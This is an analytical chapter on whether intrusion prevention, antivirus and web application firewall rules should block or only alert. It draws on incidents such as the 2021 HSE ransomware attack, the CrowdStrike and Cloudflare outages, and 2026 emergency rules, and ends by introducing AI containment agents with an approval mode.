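An alert protects an organization only if somebody acts on it in time. In 2021, antivirus software in Ireland's public health service detected an intruder's tools, but nobody stepped in, and six weeks later the intruder encrypted most of the service's computers. People who are wary of blocking can point to outages caused by security software itself. In July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of Windows machines.

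Most of these cases involve security software on individual computers rather than an IPS or a WAF. But the owner faces much the same choice, because antivirus software can either remove a malicious program it recognizes or only report it.

### Ireland's health service, March to May 2021

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services and has about 130,000 staff, 54 acute hospitals and more than 70,000 devices. Its board commissioned a review from the consultancy PwC and published it. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021) gives this sequence:

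- On March 18, an employee opened a malicious Excel file that had arrived by email, which infected the employee's workstation.
- On March 31, the workstation's antivirus software detected two programs that ransomware gangs often use. Cobalt Strike lets an intruder control a machine remotely, and Mimikatz extracts passwords from Windows. The antivirus was in monitor mode, so it blocked neither.
- From April 1 to May 6, the attacker did nothing significant that investigators could find.
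- On May 7, the attacker began using powerful administrator accounts and reached the HSE's servers. The antivirus detected Cobalt Strike on six of them, but the HSE had set it only to monitor its servers.
- Between May 8 and May 12, the attacker broke into seven hospitals.
- At about 1 a.m. on May 14, the attacker ran the Conti ransomware, which encrypts files so that their owner cannot read them without a key.

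Staff saw some of the alerts in the last two days. On May 12, the HSE's security supplier emailed about two servers and asked for a full scan, which the HSE ran. The next day the supplier reported unhandled threats on at least 16 systems, going back to May 7, and the HSE's security team asked colleagues to restart the servers. Beaumont Hospital in Dublin had also warned the HSE of suspicious activity that seemed to come from the HSE's network. HSE staff investigated and wrongly concluded that Beaumont was the source.

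The HSE responded to the ransomware by switching off all its IT systems. Staff went back to pen and paper, and five centers stopped radiation treatment. The technology news site The Stack reported that 31 of the 54 acute hospitals canceled services. The attackers had demanded almost $20 million. The HSE did not pay, but on May 20 the attackers posted a link to a decryption key anyway. Even with the key, the HSE needed until August 17 to decrypt all its servers and until September 21, 130 days after the attack, to restore about 99% of its applications. *Financial impact of cyber security attack*, a report by Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, put the HSE's direct costs in 2021 at €51 million. That figure leaves out staff time and the costs of the independently run hospitals.

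### Would blocking have stopped it?

If the antivirus had blocked the two programs on March 31, it would have made the attacker's work harder, but the attacker would still have controlled the workstation, having arranged on March 23 to keep that control after a restart. Nobody was investigating, so the attacker had plenty of time to try other tools. Blocking on the servers from May 7 might have helped more, because by then the attacker was using Cobalt Strike on one machine after another.

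A block can also make an alert look less urgent. On May 10, the antivirus at a hospital that PwC calls Hospital C detected Cobalt Strike on two systems. The hospital asked its security supplier whether to worry. The supplier replied that the antivirus had dealt with the threat and the risk was low, so the hospital did not investigate. But the antivirus had failed to quarantine the files, and four days later the ransomware ran there too.

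The Department of Health, whose network had a trusted connection to the HSE's, fared much better. The attacker got in on May 11. Two days later the department's monitoring supplier, Sophos, warned it about two pieces of malware. The department alerted the National Cyber Security Centre, hired the consultancy Grant Thornton and installed an endpoint detection and response (EDR) tool, which monitors what programs do on each machine and can stop them. When the attacker tried to run the ransomware on May 14, the tool blocked it on the vast majority of the department's systems, including its critical servers.

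Beaumont also avoided encryption. It brought in outside investigators, reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts, changed its firewall settings and used security tools it already had. PwC judged that a similar response would probably have prevented widespread encryption at the HSE.

Comparisons like this are rare because the same attacker was inside several connected networks in the same week. But the Department of Health and Beaumont did more than set their tools differently from the HSE. Both took an alert seriously and got expert help within about a day, so their success is better evidence for blocking combined with a quick response than for blocking alone. The department also interrupted its own work when it shut down some services and its email system on May 14. Staff did not get email back until May 20.

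Blocking would have left most of the HSE's other weaknesses in place. PwC found high-risk gaps in 25 of the 28 controls it considers most effective against this kind of ransomware attack. The first infected workstation had gone more than a year without new antivirus signatures. The HSE had about 15 full-time cybersecurity staff, two of them students, and more than 30,000 computers running the outdated Windows 7. Its network had few internal barriers, so an intruder could move easily between organizations. The Comptroller and Auditor General noted that the antivirus monitoring service ran from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., with staff on call at other times.

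Preventing encryption does not prevent data theft. According to *Lessons Learned from the HSE Cyber Attack* (2022), a briefing by the US health department, the attackers took 700 gigabytes of unencrypted data. PwC reports that investigators also found signs of exposed data at Beaumont. The US briefing's list of about 30 key findings includes overreliance on antivirus software but not the use of monitor mode.

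Even so, monitor mode was a poor choice for these two programs. The cost formula used earlier for IPSs can be applied here by assuming that a successful attack causes a €51 million loss and that a real intrusion left alone leads to a loss that large only 1 time in 100. If a wrong block on an office workstation costs €500, blocking is worthwhile once an alarm has about a 0.1% chance of being real. A wrong block on a hospital server could cost much more, but even at €10,000 the threshold is only about 2%. These figures rely on hindsight, because they use the loss from an exceptionally bad attack. But the people with a legitimate use for Mimikatz are mostly security testers, so an alarm about it on an ordinary employee's computer is probably real far more than 2% of the time.

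### Target, 2013

In late 2013, attackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million people from the US retailer Target. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in March 2014 that Target had recently installed a $1.6 million malware detection system from the security company FireEye. On November 30, the system raised an alert as the attackers installed software to move the stolen card numbers out of Target's network. A monitoring team in Bangalore passed the alert to Target's security center in Minneapolis, which did not act on it. Target removed the malware in mid-December, after federal investigators contacted the company.

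FireEye's system had an option to delete malware automatically. Two unnamed people who audited the system's performance after the breach told Bloomberg Businessweek that Target's security team had turned this option off. Target confirmed that its staff had reviewed some of the signs and decided they did not need immediate follow-up, which supports the account of the missed alert but not the claim about the setting. Staff of a US Senate committee repeated the claim in a report that month, but they relied on published accounts and did not confirm it independently.

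Turning the option off was not clearly unusual or careless. The security chief of Bombardier Aerospace, another FireEye customer, told the magazine that security teams typically want to make the final decision themselves. Target had people in two countries to make that decision, and they received the alert.

It is also unclear how much automatic deletion would have helped. The attackers reportedly installed several versions of their software, so they might have replaced any that the system deleted. But according to the magazine, they did not start moving card numbers out of the network until December 2. Even a few days' delay could have reduced the theft, and repeated deletions might have persuaded someone to investigate.

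### McAfee and Microsoft: blocking the wrong files

On April 21, 2010, McAfee sent its business customers a routine antivirus update with a faulty signature. On many computers running Windows XP, the antivirus wrongly flagged svchost.exe as a virus and removed it. Windows uses that file to run background services, and without it the computers lost their network connections and many restarted repeatedly.

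McAfee withdrew the update within hours and issued a corrected one. Computers without a network connection could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair many machines in person. McAfee estimated that the fault had affected less than half a percent of its business customers, but some were large organizations. Several hospitals in Rhode Island stopped treating emergency patients who did not have serious injuries. McAfee said that a recent change to its testing process had let the faulty update through.

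Microsoft made a similar mistake on January 13, 2023. Its Defender security software has a rule that stops macros, small programs inside Office documents, from using certain Windows functions. After an update, the rule also matched ordinary shortcuts, the icons people click to open programs. Defender deleted shortcuts from desktops, taskbars and Start menus. The programs were still installed, but many people could not find them.

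Microsoft advised administrators to switch the rule to audit mode, its name for detection-only mode, and corrected the rule the same day. It then published a script that recreated the shortcuts for some common programs. Computers where the rule was already in audit mode kept their shortcuts.

In both incidents, the software worked as designed but blocked something harmless because a faulty rule matched it. Owners who had set the software only to report would have received many false alarms and lost no files, but they would have had to deal with every genuine virus or malicious macro themselves.

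### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The CrowdStrike outage had a different cause. CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that looks for signs of attack on each computer. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of detection rule, added in February 2024, that had 21 input fields when the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. This caused no trouble for months because every rule of this type accepted anything in the last field, so the sensor never read it. All 12 automated test cases also accepted anything in that field.

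On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a specific value in the 21st field. The sensor's list had only 20 values, so it read memory past the end of the list and crashed Windows. The program that checked new rules before release had passed this one because it was also written for 21 values.

CrowdStrike released the rule at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024) puts the number of affected Windows machines at more than 8.5 million. Withdrawing the rule did not fix computers that had already crashed, so staff at first had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike introduced automated methods on July 22, and about 99% of Windows sensors were back online by July 29.

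CrowdStrike then made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it. It also began testing new rules more thoroughly and releasing them in stages, and gave customers more control over when and where they receive them.

CrowdStrike says the faulty rule was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques. It did not block anything. A machine was at risk if it had a recent version of the Windows sensor and received the update during those 78 minutes. Those conditions did not include having prevention turned on, so machines that used Falcon only to detect attacks would presumably have crashed too.

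### Cloudflare, July 2019: a rule in simulate mode

Even a rule in detection-only mode can cause an outage, as one did at Cloudflare, whose servers sit between many websites and their visitors. On July 2, 2019, a Cloudflare engineer released a new web application firewall rule against cross-site scripting, an attack that gets a website to run malicious code in visitors' browsers. The rule was in simulate mode, so it could not block anything, but within minutes it made websites around the world unreachable.

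Graham-Cumming (2019) explains how the rule caused the outage in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*. The rule contained a pattern that meant, in effect, "anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything". The software tried the many ways of dividing a piece of text between the first two "anythings" one after another. It needed 23 steps to match "x=x", but 555 when there were 20 x's after the equals sign. On real requests, this used up the processors on every Cloudflare machine that handled web traffic.

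Before the release, Cloudflare tested the WAF with a large collection of requests to check that it blocked attacks and let legitimate visitors through. The new rule passed, but no test measured how much processing it needed. A safeguard against excessive processor use would have helped, but an engineer had removed it by mistake a few weeks earlier.

At one point Cloudflare had lost 80% of its traffic. Its staff wondered at first whether this was a new kind of attack. Once they identified the WAF as the cause, they struggled to turn it off because they reached their internal controls through Cloudflare's own failing service. They shut down the WAF worldwide at 14:07 UTC, and traffic was back to normal two minutes later, 27 minutes after the rule's release. The WAF stayed off until 14:52, which left customers' websites without it for about 45 minutes, although Cloudflare's other protections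 kept running.

Cloudflare restored the safeguard and checked all 3,868 of its managed rules for similar patterns. It also planned to switch to pattern-matching software with a guaranteed limit on running time, and to release rules in stages except in emergencies.

Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks* (2019), an independent analysis, lists running simulated rules on the same machines as enforced ones as a contributing factor. Testing a rule on separate machines with a copy of the traffic avoids this danger, but the extra equipment could be expensive for a network of Cloudflare's size.

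### Cloudflare, November and December 2025

Cloudflare had two more large outages in late 2025. In the first, a single fault caused crashes for some customers and wrong blocks for others. Cloudflare scores each request on how likely it is to come from a bot, and customers can write rules that block requests with bad scores. The scoring model depends on a file of traits to look for, which Cloudflare updates every few minutes.

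On November 18, a change to database permissions filled that file with duplicate entries. As Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, describes, the software had room for 200 traits and normally used about 60, but the new file went over the limit. Cloudflare was then moving its customers from one version of its proxy software to another, and the two versions failed differently:

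- The newer version crashed, and visitors saw error pages.
- The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which marked it as a bot. Customers with rules to block bots turned away large numbers of real visitors.

Customers on the older version whose rules did not use the score noticed nothing, and a rule that only logged low scores would not have blocked anyone. On the newer version, changing a rule from "block" to "log" would not have prevented the errors. By Prince's timeline, most traffic recovered after about three hours, when Cloudflare replaced the file with an earlier one. The company's staff had again first suspected an attack.

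On December 5, Cloudflare was increasing the amount of each request that its WAF could inspect, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, to protect customers against a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal tool for testing WAF rules could not handle the larger size. Engineers switched it off because they did not need it at the time and it did not affect customers' traffic.

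According to Cloudflare (2025), the engineers followed an established procedure for disabling a rule, but nobody had used it before on a rule that ran other rules. The older proxy software skipped the rule correctly. Then, because of a bug that had been in the code for years, it looked for the results the rule would have produced, found none, and returned an error to the visitor instead of the website.

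The fault affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic and lasted about 25 minutes, until engineers reversed the change. These customers were on the older proxy and used Cloudflare's managed WAF rules. As with CrowdStrike, whether they had set those rules to block or only to log apparently made no difference.

### Which outages would detection-only mode have prevented?

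In a software failure, the security software itself crashes, exhausts the machine's resources or returns errors, whether or not it has judged anything to be an attack. A person whose computer or website has stopped working may not be able to tell this from a wrong block, but detection-only mode prevents wrong blocks but not software failures.

| Incident | Type of failure | Time until most service returned | Would detection-only mode have prevented it? |
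|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee, April 2010 | Wrong block | Days for some owners | Yes |
| Microsoft Defender, January 2023 | Wrong block | Days for some owners | Yes |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Software failure | About 10 days for 99% of sensors | No |
| Cloudflare, July 2019 | Software failure | 27 minutes | No, the rule was already in simulate mode |
| Cloudflare, November 2025, newer proxy | Software failure | About 3 hours | No |
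| Cloudflare, November 2025, older proxy | Wrong block | About 3 hours | Yes, for customers who would otherwise have blocked on the score |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Software failure | About 25 minutes | No |

The CrowdStrike outage is therefore a poor argument for leaving a rule on alert, and a better one for controlling how updates arrive or asking whether security software needs to run in the kernel. The McAfee and Defender incidents are valid reasons to hesitate over blocking, because they show that even a leading vendor's rules can misfire on ordinary files.

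Recovery times depended more on where the software ran than on the type of failure. Cloudflare could repair its own servers centrally within minutes of finding the cause. McAfee and CrowdStrike also withdrew their faulty updates fairly quickly, but the damaged computers belonged to customers and had to be repaired one by one.

These incidents also show a flaw in the cost formula, which treats each wrong block as a separate event. A bad update repeats the same mistake on every machine at nearly the same time. Suppose a company has 10,000 computers and a technician needs 15 minutes to repair one. If a rule misfires on a single computer, one user loses part of a morning. If it misfires on all of them, the repairs take 2,500 hours, or about 16 working days for a team of 20 technicians, and there are no spare machines to use in the meantime. Measuring a rule's false alarms over a two-week trial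 doesn't capture this risk, because next month's update may change the rule.

Releasing updates in stages protects against both types of failure. If CrowdStrike had sent its July rule to 1% of machines and waited an hour, it would probably have seen those machines go offline and stopped the release. But releasing in stages also delays protection. Cloudflare had exempted WAF rules from its staged process so that it could respond quickly when attackers began to use a newly published flaw, and its work in December 2025 was urgent for the same reason.

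After the 2019 outage, Cloudflare promised to release non-emergency WAF rules in stages. But in 2025 it was still sending other changes to its whole network within seconds, and both of that year's outages began with such a change. *Code Orange* (2025), published two weeks after the December outage, is Cloudflare's plan to extend staged releases to configuration changes. It describes near-instant changes as useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

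The plan also changes what happens when a security module breaks. Cloudflare decided that when the bot module failed, its proxy should have given traffic a default score and let it through instead of dropping it. Failing open in this way is the opposite of Suricata's default, and it would have kept most of the affected websites running in November.

### Why the published cases cannot settle the argument

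Organizations seldom publish the attacks they prevented. When a tool blocks an intruder's first program, there may be nothing left to investigate, and nobody can say whether the attack would have become as serious as the one on the HSE. Small mistaken blocks also seldom become known outside the organization. The Burbank parks department's lost tree records are public knowledge only because a manager happened to describe them to a journalist. Most cases that become public are disasters, so readers can learn from them how each kind of failure happens but can't estimate how often it does.

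What the public learns also depends on who writes the account. The HSE, a public body, published a long and unflattering review by outsiders. Much of what is known about Target's settings comes from unnamed people. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare wrote their own accounts, which are detailed and candid about technical causes but leave other things out. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) points out that Cloudflare did not say how risky its engineers thought the change was before they made it. If they considered it routine, telling them to take more care with risky changes would not have helped.

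Graham-Cumming reports that Cloudflare handled 476 requests to change its managed WAF rules in the 60 days before the 2019 outage, or about 2,900 a year. The company had gone six years without a global outage. The rate of changes was probably lower in earlier years, but the figures suggest that at most one change in several thousand brought down the network. They do not show how many of the other changes wrongly blocked visitors to a few customers' sites. There is no comparable estimate, even a rough one, for the HSE, because nobody has counted the organizations that had antivirus software in monitor mode that spring and came to no harm.

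## 2014 to 2026: where blocking became the normal setting

Many operators left their rules set to alert only because they had no time to check them. Some vendors now do part of this checking. They test new rules on many customers' traffic and switch the reliable ones to blocking. In emergencies, they release rules that block from the start.

### Who ends the trial

The security software company Trend Micro ships some of its intrusion prevention rules for important server applications in "Detect Only" mode. After monitoring these rules for a while and confirming that they cause no false detections, it switches them to "Prevent" in the next update. Rules for important, high-risk flaws always ship in "Prevent".

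The exception fits the earlier cost formula, because a dangerous flaw raises both the cost of an unblocked attack and its chance of success. A rule written for one flaw also tends to be narrower than a general rule against SQL injection, so its alarms are more likely to be real.

A supplier can also test a rule on far more traffic than any one owner has. If a rule wrongly matches none of *n* independent harmless requests, its highest plausible false-positive rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, by a common rule of thumb. A shop that handles 100,000 harmless requests a day gets 1.4 million in a two-week trial. Even if the trial produces no false positives, the true rate could still be about 2 per million, or one wrong block every five days. If a supplier tests the rule on a billion harmless requests and finds no false positives, the limit falls to about 3 per billion, or one wrong block in about nine years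 for the same shop.

That calculation holds only if the shop's traffic resembles the supplier's sample, and it may not. In March 2025, Cloudflare released a rule against a flaw in Next.js, a framework for building websites. Legitimate requests then failed on sites that used certain outside login services, so Cloudflare made the rule opt-in.

Some suppliers leave administrators to switch new protections from detecting to blocking. In *Why does IPS protections set to Prevent show Detect in log?*, a thread on Check Point's user forum, one respondent explains that most of the company's IPS profiles put newly downloaded protections in "Staging Mode", where they only detect until an administrator changes them. The administrator who started the thread had chosen staging because he worked for the customer only one day a week and could not deal with false positives on other days. He then found that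 the whole gateway was in detect-only mode, so even the protections he had set to "Prevent" were not blocking.

Cloudflare typically announces a new rule about a week ahead and releases it in Log, its name for detection-only mode. Its release notes, collected in Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2026), show what happens next. Between August 11 and October 14, 2026, new rules and improved versions of old ones reached blocking mode in these ways:

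| Type of release | Moved from Log to Block | Blocked from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 23 | 4 |
| Emergency | 0 | 8 |

If customers accept the defaults, these rules start blocking without further action, whereas rules under Check Point's staging stay on alert unless someone acts.

Cloudflare does not enforce every rule it writes. In May 2026, it moved a rule for one Fortinet flaw from Log to Block. It also released several general rules against command injection but left them switched off. Trials in Log mode also miss some problems. Cloudflare moved an improved rule against cross-site scripting from Log to Block on August 25 and reversed the change three weeks later.

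Most rules in AWS's managed rule groups block by default, while a new WAF policy on Microsoft's Azure normally starts in Detection mode.

### Moving to blocking in steps

Fastly's *Start here*, a setup guide for its WAF, describes staged enforcement, in which an owner moves from detection-only to blocking gradually. A new site starts in "Not Blocking". Fastly suggests trying the WAF first on a staging site, which is a private copy of the real one, and then going through the same steps in production:

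1. The WAF logs suspicious requests and lets everything through. The owner can run an attack scanner against the site to check that the WAF recognizes the attacks.
2. The owner turns on threshold blocking. When an address has sent enough suspicious requests, the WAF flags it and for a set time blocks any further requests from it that look like attacks.
3. The owner can turn on immediate blocking, which refuses any request containing at least one sign of an attack.

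Threshold blocking avoids many wrong blocks because a customer who types one odd sentence rarely does it dozens of times. Even a flagged customer can keep using the site with ordinary requests, which the shunning systems of the 1990s did not allow. But an attack that needs only one request can succeed before the WAF flags anyone.

The Core Rule Set also lets owners enforce rules on only a share of traffic. If a rule set would wrongly block 100 of a shop's requests a day, applying it to 5% of traffic reduces that to about five. It also lets 95% of attacks through, and an attacker who is blocked once can try again. Partial enforcement is therefore a sensible way to find problems during a rollout but a poor permanent setting.

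A third way is to enforce rules on one application or page at a time. In September 2026 Cloudflare introduced Application Profiles, which learn what valid requests to an application look like, such as the usual length of a field or the characters it contains. The profiles label requests that don't fit, but don't block them. Owners review the labels and write blocking rules for a particular site or path. This could work well for custom software that no supplier understands. However, the owner again has to finish the trial and turn on blocking, and many earlier rollouts stalled at that stage.

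The sources give few firm criteria for moving to the next step. Trend Micro waits until it finds no false detections, and Fastly strongly recommends watching traffic for at least two weeks before blocking. A waiting period alone is a weak test for a quiet site, which may get too little harmless traffic to reveal a rule's false detections. An owner would do better to also require a minimum number of requests, and to make sure someone can return a single rule to logging without turning off the rest.

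### Emergency rules, 2014 to 2025

In an emergency, there is no time to try a rule in detection-only mode before using it to block. In September 2014, after researchers disclosed Shellshock, a flaw in a command program used on many servers, Cloudflare began blocking attacks for its paying customers and extended the protection to free ones within days. In 2020, it released a rule for a flaw in F5's BIG-IP network equipment and set it to block by default for every customer with access to its web application firewall.

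Log4Shell, in December 2021, was harder to block. It affected Log4j, a component that many Java programs use to keep logs. An attacker who got a short command into a log could make the server fetch and run the attacker's code. Cloudflare released blocking rules on December 10, a day after the flaw became widely known. Attackers soon disguised the command by having Log4j assemble it from separate letters, so suppliers had to keep revising their rules.

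In late 2025, suppliers had a few days' warning of React2Shell, a flaw in React that let an attacker run code on a server with a single request. A researcher reported it to Meta on November 29, and patches came out on December 3, according to *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, a page by the security vendor Miggo. Cloudflare deployed its firewall rule the day before the patches, according to its *WAF Release* (2025). The company announced that the rule would block by default for both free and paying customers.

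A WAF inspects only the first part of a long request, so attackers got around suppliers' rules by putting enough junk data at the start to push the attack past that part. Miggo lists Cloudflare's inspection limits as 8 kilobytes for its Pro and Business plans, 128 kilobytes for Enterprise and 1 megabyte for free sites.

On December 5, Cloudflare tried to raise the limit to 1 megabyte for everyone, and this work led to its outage that day. Inspecting more text caused a surge of false positives from existing rules, so Cloudflare withdrew the automatic change and let paying customers request it. A megabyte contains 128 times as much text as 8 kilobytes, which gives every rule many more chances to match something harmless. Even a perfectly accurate React rule could therefore require a change that made hundreds of older rules less accurate. On December 10, Cloudflare released an improved version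 of the React rule, again set to block.

AWS customers had a similar choice. Miggo recommended adding a rule that counts content as a match if it is too long to inspect. This catches padded attacks, but it may also stop legitimate large uploads.

### PHP2Shell, October 2026

On October 20, 2026, the PHP project announced that it would fix two critical flaws the next day at 14:00 UTC. About 70% of websites use PHP, and the flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Helme (2026) explains in *Responding to php2shell, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619* that details leaked before the fixes were ready.

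Cloudflare (2026) deployed default protections before the official disclosure. They were active by 03:02 UTC on October 21, about 11 hours before the scheduled fixes, according to EconoTimes' *Cloudflare Enabled PHP Firewall Protections Before Oct. 21 Fixes* (2026). Two days later, CrowdSec, another WAF supplier, told existing users in *PHP2Shell Virtual Patching* (2026) that automatic updates had already protected them. These owners did not need a meeting or a change request to get the virtual patch.

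Cloudflare's rules took effect before the fixes were released, but after attackers had started trying to exploit the flaws. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes a report from Amazon that its decoy servers received an attempt on October 17, more than three days before the rules took effect. PHP's security team said when it released the fixes that it had seen no working exploit in use outside testing, so the attempt may have failed.

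Some owners without such rules considered a cruder measure. Tsai reproduces a setting that refuses every request in the "multipart" format, which browsers use to upload files. It reduces the risk but also blocks every legitimate upload. A PHP developer warned that only updating PHP would solve the problem.

The hosting control panel cPanel offered an emergency ModSecurity fix for PHP2Shell that turned on request-body inspection across a whole server. Old rules unrelated to PHP2Shell could then match text they had not inspected before. *PHP2Shell ModSecurity Fix Blocking CMS Saves* (Taylor, 2026) reports that these rules wrongly blocked people from saving pages in WordPress and Joomla. A site owner might never have touched the old rules and could easily have blamed the new one.

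Cloudflare also used PHP2Shell to introduce a different kind of blocking, called full transaction detection, which compares each request with the website's response (Cloudflare, 2026). Antipov (2026), in *Хакер уже внутри, но секреты ещё можно спасти*, a Russian news report, gives the example of an attacker who changes a download link to request a site's database settings. The request alone does not prove that anything is wrong, because the server may refuse it. If the response contains what looks like a configuration file, the WAF can replace it with an error page.

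Waiting for the response makes a wrong block less likely, because the WAF has evidence that the attack worked. But by then the server has already acted on the request, as with the Core Rule Set's checks on responses.

The blocking rules were still incomplete. On October 27, Cloudflare (2026) invited researchers to try to bypass its PHP protections in a contest linked to its bug bounty program. It revised the rules on October 28, October 30 and November 3 in response to their reports, according to Releasebot's copy of its release notes, *Application Security Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The contest probably closed gaps that attackers would otherwise have found, but customers who had relied on the first version of the rules without updating PHP had been less safe than they thought.

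A cloud WAF also protects only the traffic that passes through it. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that attackers compromised 24 firewalls after using PHP2Shell against targets in four countries. Traffic to an organization's own firewalls usually doesn't pass through the service that filters its website, so the service's blocking rules would not have protected those firewalls.

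### Java4Shell and Ruby2Shell, November 2026

Four weeks later, on November 18, Cloudflare (2026) released six rules for Java4Shell, a flaw in how Java decodes Base64. Base64 is a way of writing any kind of data as plain text. The rules are available only on paid plans, and by default they log matching requests without blocking them. According to Releasebot's copy of the release notes, Cloudflare chose this setting because of the risk of false positives. The rules look for malformed Base64, which ordinary software presumably sometimes produces by mistake.

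CrowdSec, by contrast, offers a free rule that blocks the malformed Base64 (*Java4Shell virtual patch*, 2026). CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026) reports that the company had a rule ready 14 hours after disclosure and that there was still no mass exploitation by November 30. Up to then, Cloudflare's caution had probably done its customers little harm. If attackers started to use the flaw widely, logging would become a much worse choice, and customers would depend on somebody changing the setting.

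On November 20, two days after its Java rules, Cloudflare (2026) announced that it was blocking Ruby2Shell, a flaw affecting websites written in Ruby, for all customers, including free plans. On October 30 it had released an emergency rule for a flaw in the image tool Nuxt Image, but left it switched off because it offered only partial coverage. Emergency rules do not always block by default, so owners still need to check the release notes.

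Advance warning makes it easier to block from the start. Molteni, Choi and colleagues, in *Cloudflare WAF protects WordPress applications from two high-severity vulnerabilities*, report that the WordPress security team told Cloudflare about the flaws before making them public so that Cloudflare could prepare. A supplier that learns of a flaw only when it becomes public has to write and test its rule while attackers are working from the same information.

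### What the 90% figures count

Imperva, which sells a WAF, advertises that more than 90% of its customers deploy it in blocking mode. In a listing for a security trade fair, Fastly also claims that more than 90% use "full blocking mode". These figures are far above the 42% in Ponemon's 2013 survey. They also seem to conflict with Fastly's guide, in which every new site starts without blocking.

Fastly's two statements can both be true, because one describes a customer's first day and the other describes customers at all stages. A customer that watches traffic for two weeks and then keeps the product for three years spends about 1% of that time in the trial. Even if every customer started in "Not Blocking", nearly all could be blocking on any given day, as long as most finished the trial.

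The meaning of "full blocking mode" is less clear. A customer may have dozens of sites, and neither company explains whether a customer with only one blocking site counts. According to Fastly's guide, changing the mode to "Blocking" turns on threshold blocking first, and immediate blocking requires a further step. If the 90% includes customers who use only threshold blocking, some of them let through single requests that the WAF recognizes as attacks.

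The figures also cover a selected group. As with TippingPoint's customers in 2008, companies that want to block may have picked a product known for it, and those that give up on a product stop being customers. Fastly includes paid implementation services in a customer's first order for each deployment option, so its customers get help at the stage where many others stall. In a trade-fair listing, Fastly claims that the WAF works "without rules tuning", but in its documentation it warns about false positives and explains how to adjust thresholds and write exceptions.

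A company can also be in the 90% for one supplier while leaving another supplier's WAF in alert-only mode. CyCognito's *Research Reveals More Than Half of Enterprise External Assets Lack WAF Protection* (2025) found that large enterprises ran 12 different WAF products on average. The suppliers' claims are good evidence that routine blocking is possible with some products and some help, but they don't establish what share of all WAFs block.

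Someone could measure that share directly by sending harmless imitations of attacks to many websites and seeing which ones refuse them. *Finding Web Assets That Are Underprotected* (Kleyman, 2026) describes a commercial service from Ionix that does this for its customers. Its table shows 14% of assets with a WAF in monitor-only mode, but the table is a sample report on 85 assets, not a survey result. A WAF that uses threshold blocking would let the first few test requests through, so it might look as if it never blocked, although Kleyman calls the difference between the modes "unambiguous".

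Kleyman also describes how a WAF can stop blocking after it has been set to block. An engineer may switch it to monitoring while releasing a new feature and forget to switch it back, or another team may change the policy to investigate a fault. A supplier's count of customers who have turned on blocking would still include these customers unless the supplier kept checking.

### What a blocking firewall still lets through

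Miggo tested leading WAFs against more than 360 publicly known flaws. Help Net Security's *More than half of public vulnerabilities bypass leading WAFs* reports that 52% of the exploits got past the default rules, even under favorable conditions. Suppliers took an average of 41 days to publish a rule for a specific flaw. Miggo, which sells a product that writes tailored rules, claims that such rules would stop more than 91% of the exploits that got through. The article gives no false-positive rate for the tailored rules, so readers cannot judge whether an owner could safely enforce them.

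Suppliers probably release rules quickly for famous flaws and take much longer over obscure ones, which would explain how the average can be 41 days when Cloudflare had a rule for React2Shell before the patch. An owner who judges a WAF by its response to famous flaws will probably overestimate it.

Attackers can also use a blocking WAF to improve their attacks, because they learn from each refusal that they need to try something else. Cloudflare's *We tested our own WAF with frontier AI models* (2026) describes an automated tester that does this, changing each request depending on whether the WAF blocked or passed the last one. Cloudflare ran it in a staging environment on six categories of attack and found gaps that a fixed list of test requests might have missed. Cloudflare could fix those gaps, but attackers also have access to capable models.

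These results are a reason to use other defenses alongside a WAF. Leaving the WAF in detection-only mode would not help, because it misses the same attacks in that mode.

Many websites have no WAF in front of them. CyCognito, which sells tools for finding such gaps, examined more than 500,000 internet-facing assets belonging to companies in the Forbes Global 2000. Of these, 52.3% of those in the cloud and 66.4% of the others had no WAF. Some assets, such as pages of fixed text, may not need one. But among assets that collected personal information, nearly 40% in the cloud and 63.4% elsewhere also had none.

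A rough calculation shows how much the mode matters compared with these other gaps. It assumes that 47.7% of a company's cloud assets have a WAF, that 90% of those WAFs block, and that a blocking WAF stops 48% of exploits. An exploit aimed at a random asset then has about a 21% chance of being blocked. Switching the remaining WAFs to blocking would raise this to about 23%, while putting a WAF in front of every asset, with 90% of them blocking, would raise it to about 43%. These results are only illustrative, because the inputs come from different vendors and populations and attackers do not choose targets at random. A company whose WAFs mostly block already would probably benefit more from finding its unprotected sites than from converting its last few WAFs. For a company with most of its WAFs still on alert, changing the mode could be the cheaper improvement, since it has already paid for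 them.

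## 2024 to 2026: what the record predicts for AI agents that contain attacks

By 2026, security suppliers were also selling AI agents for a later stage of an attack, when an intruder may already be inside. These agents handle containment, which means limiting an intrusion under way, for example by isolating a laptop or disabling an account. Containment can also stop a colleague from working, so the owner of a containment agent faces much the same choice as the owner of an IPS.

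Suppose an employee's account signs in from an unfamiliar country at 3 a.m. and starts downloading files. A containment agent would do the following:

1. It reads the alarm that the sign-in set off.
2. It gathers evidence, such as the account's earlier sign-ins and recent activity on the employee's laptop.
3. It judges whether the alarm is real and chooses an action, such as suspending the account.
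4. It takes the action, or proposes it and waits for a person to authorize it. The second setting is called approval mode.

Without an agent, analysts do most of this by hand, usually as part of a security operations center (SOC), the team that monitors an organization's alarms.

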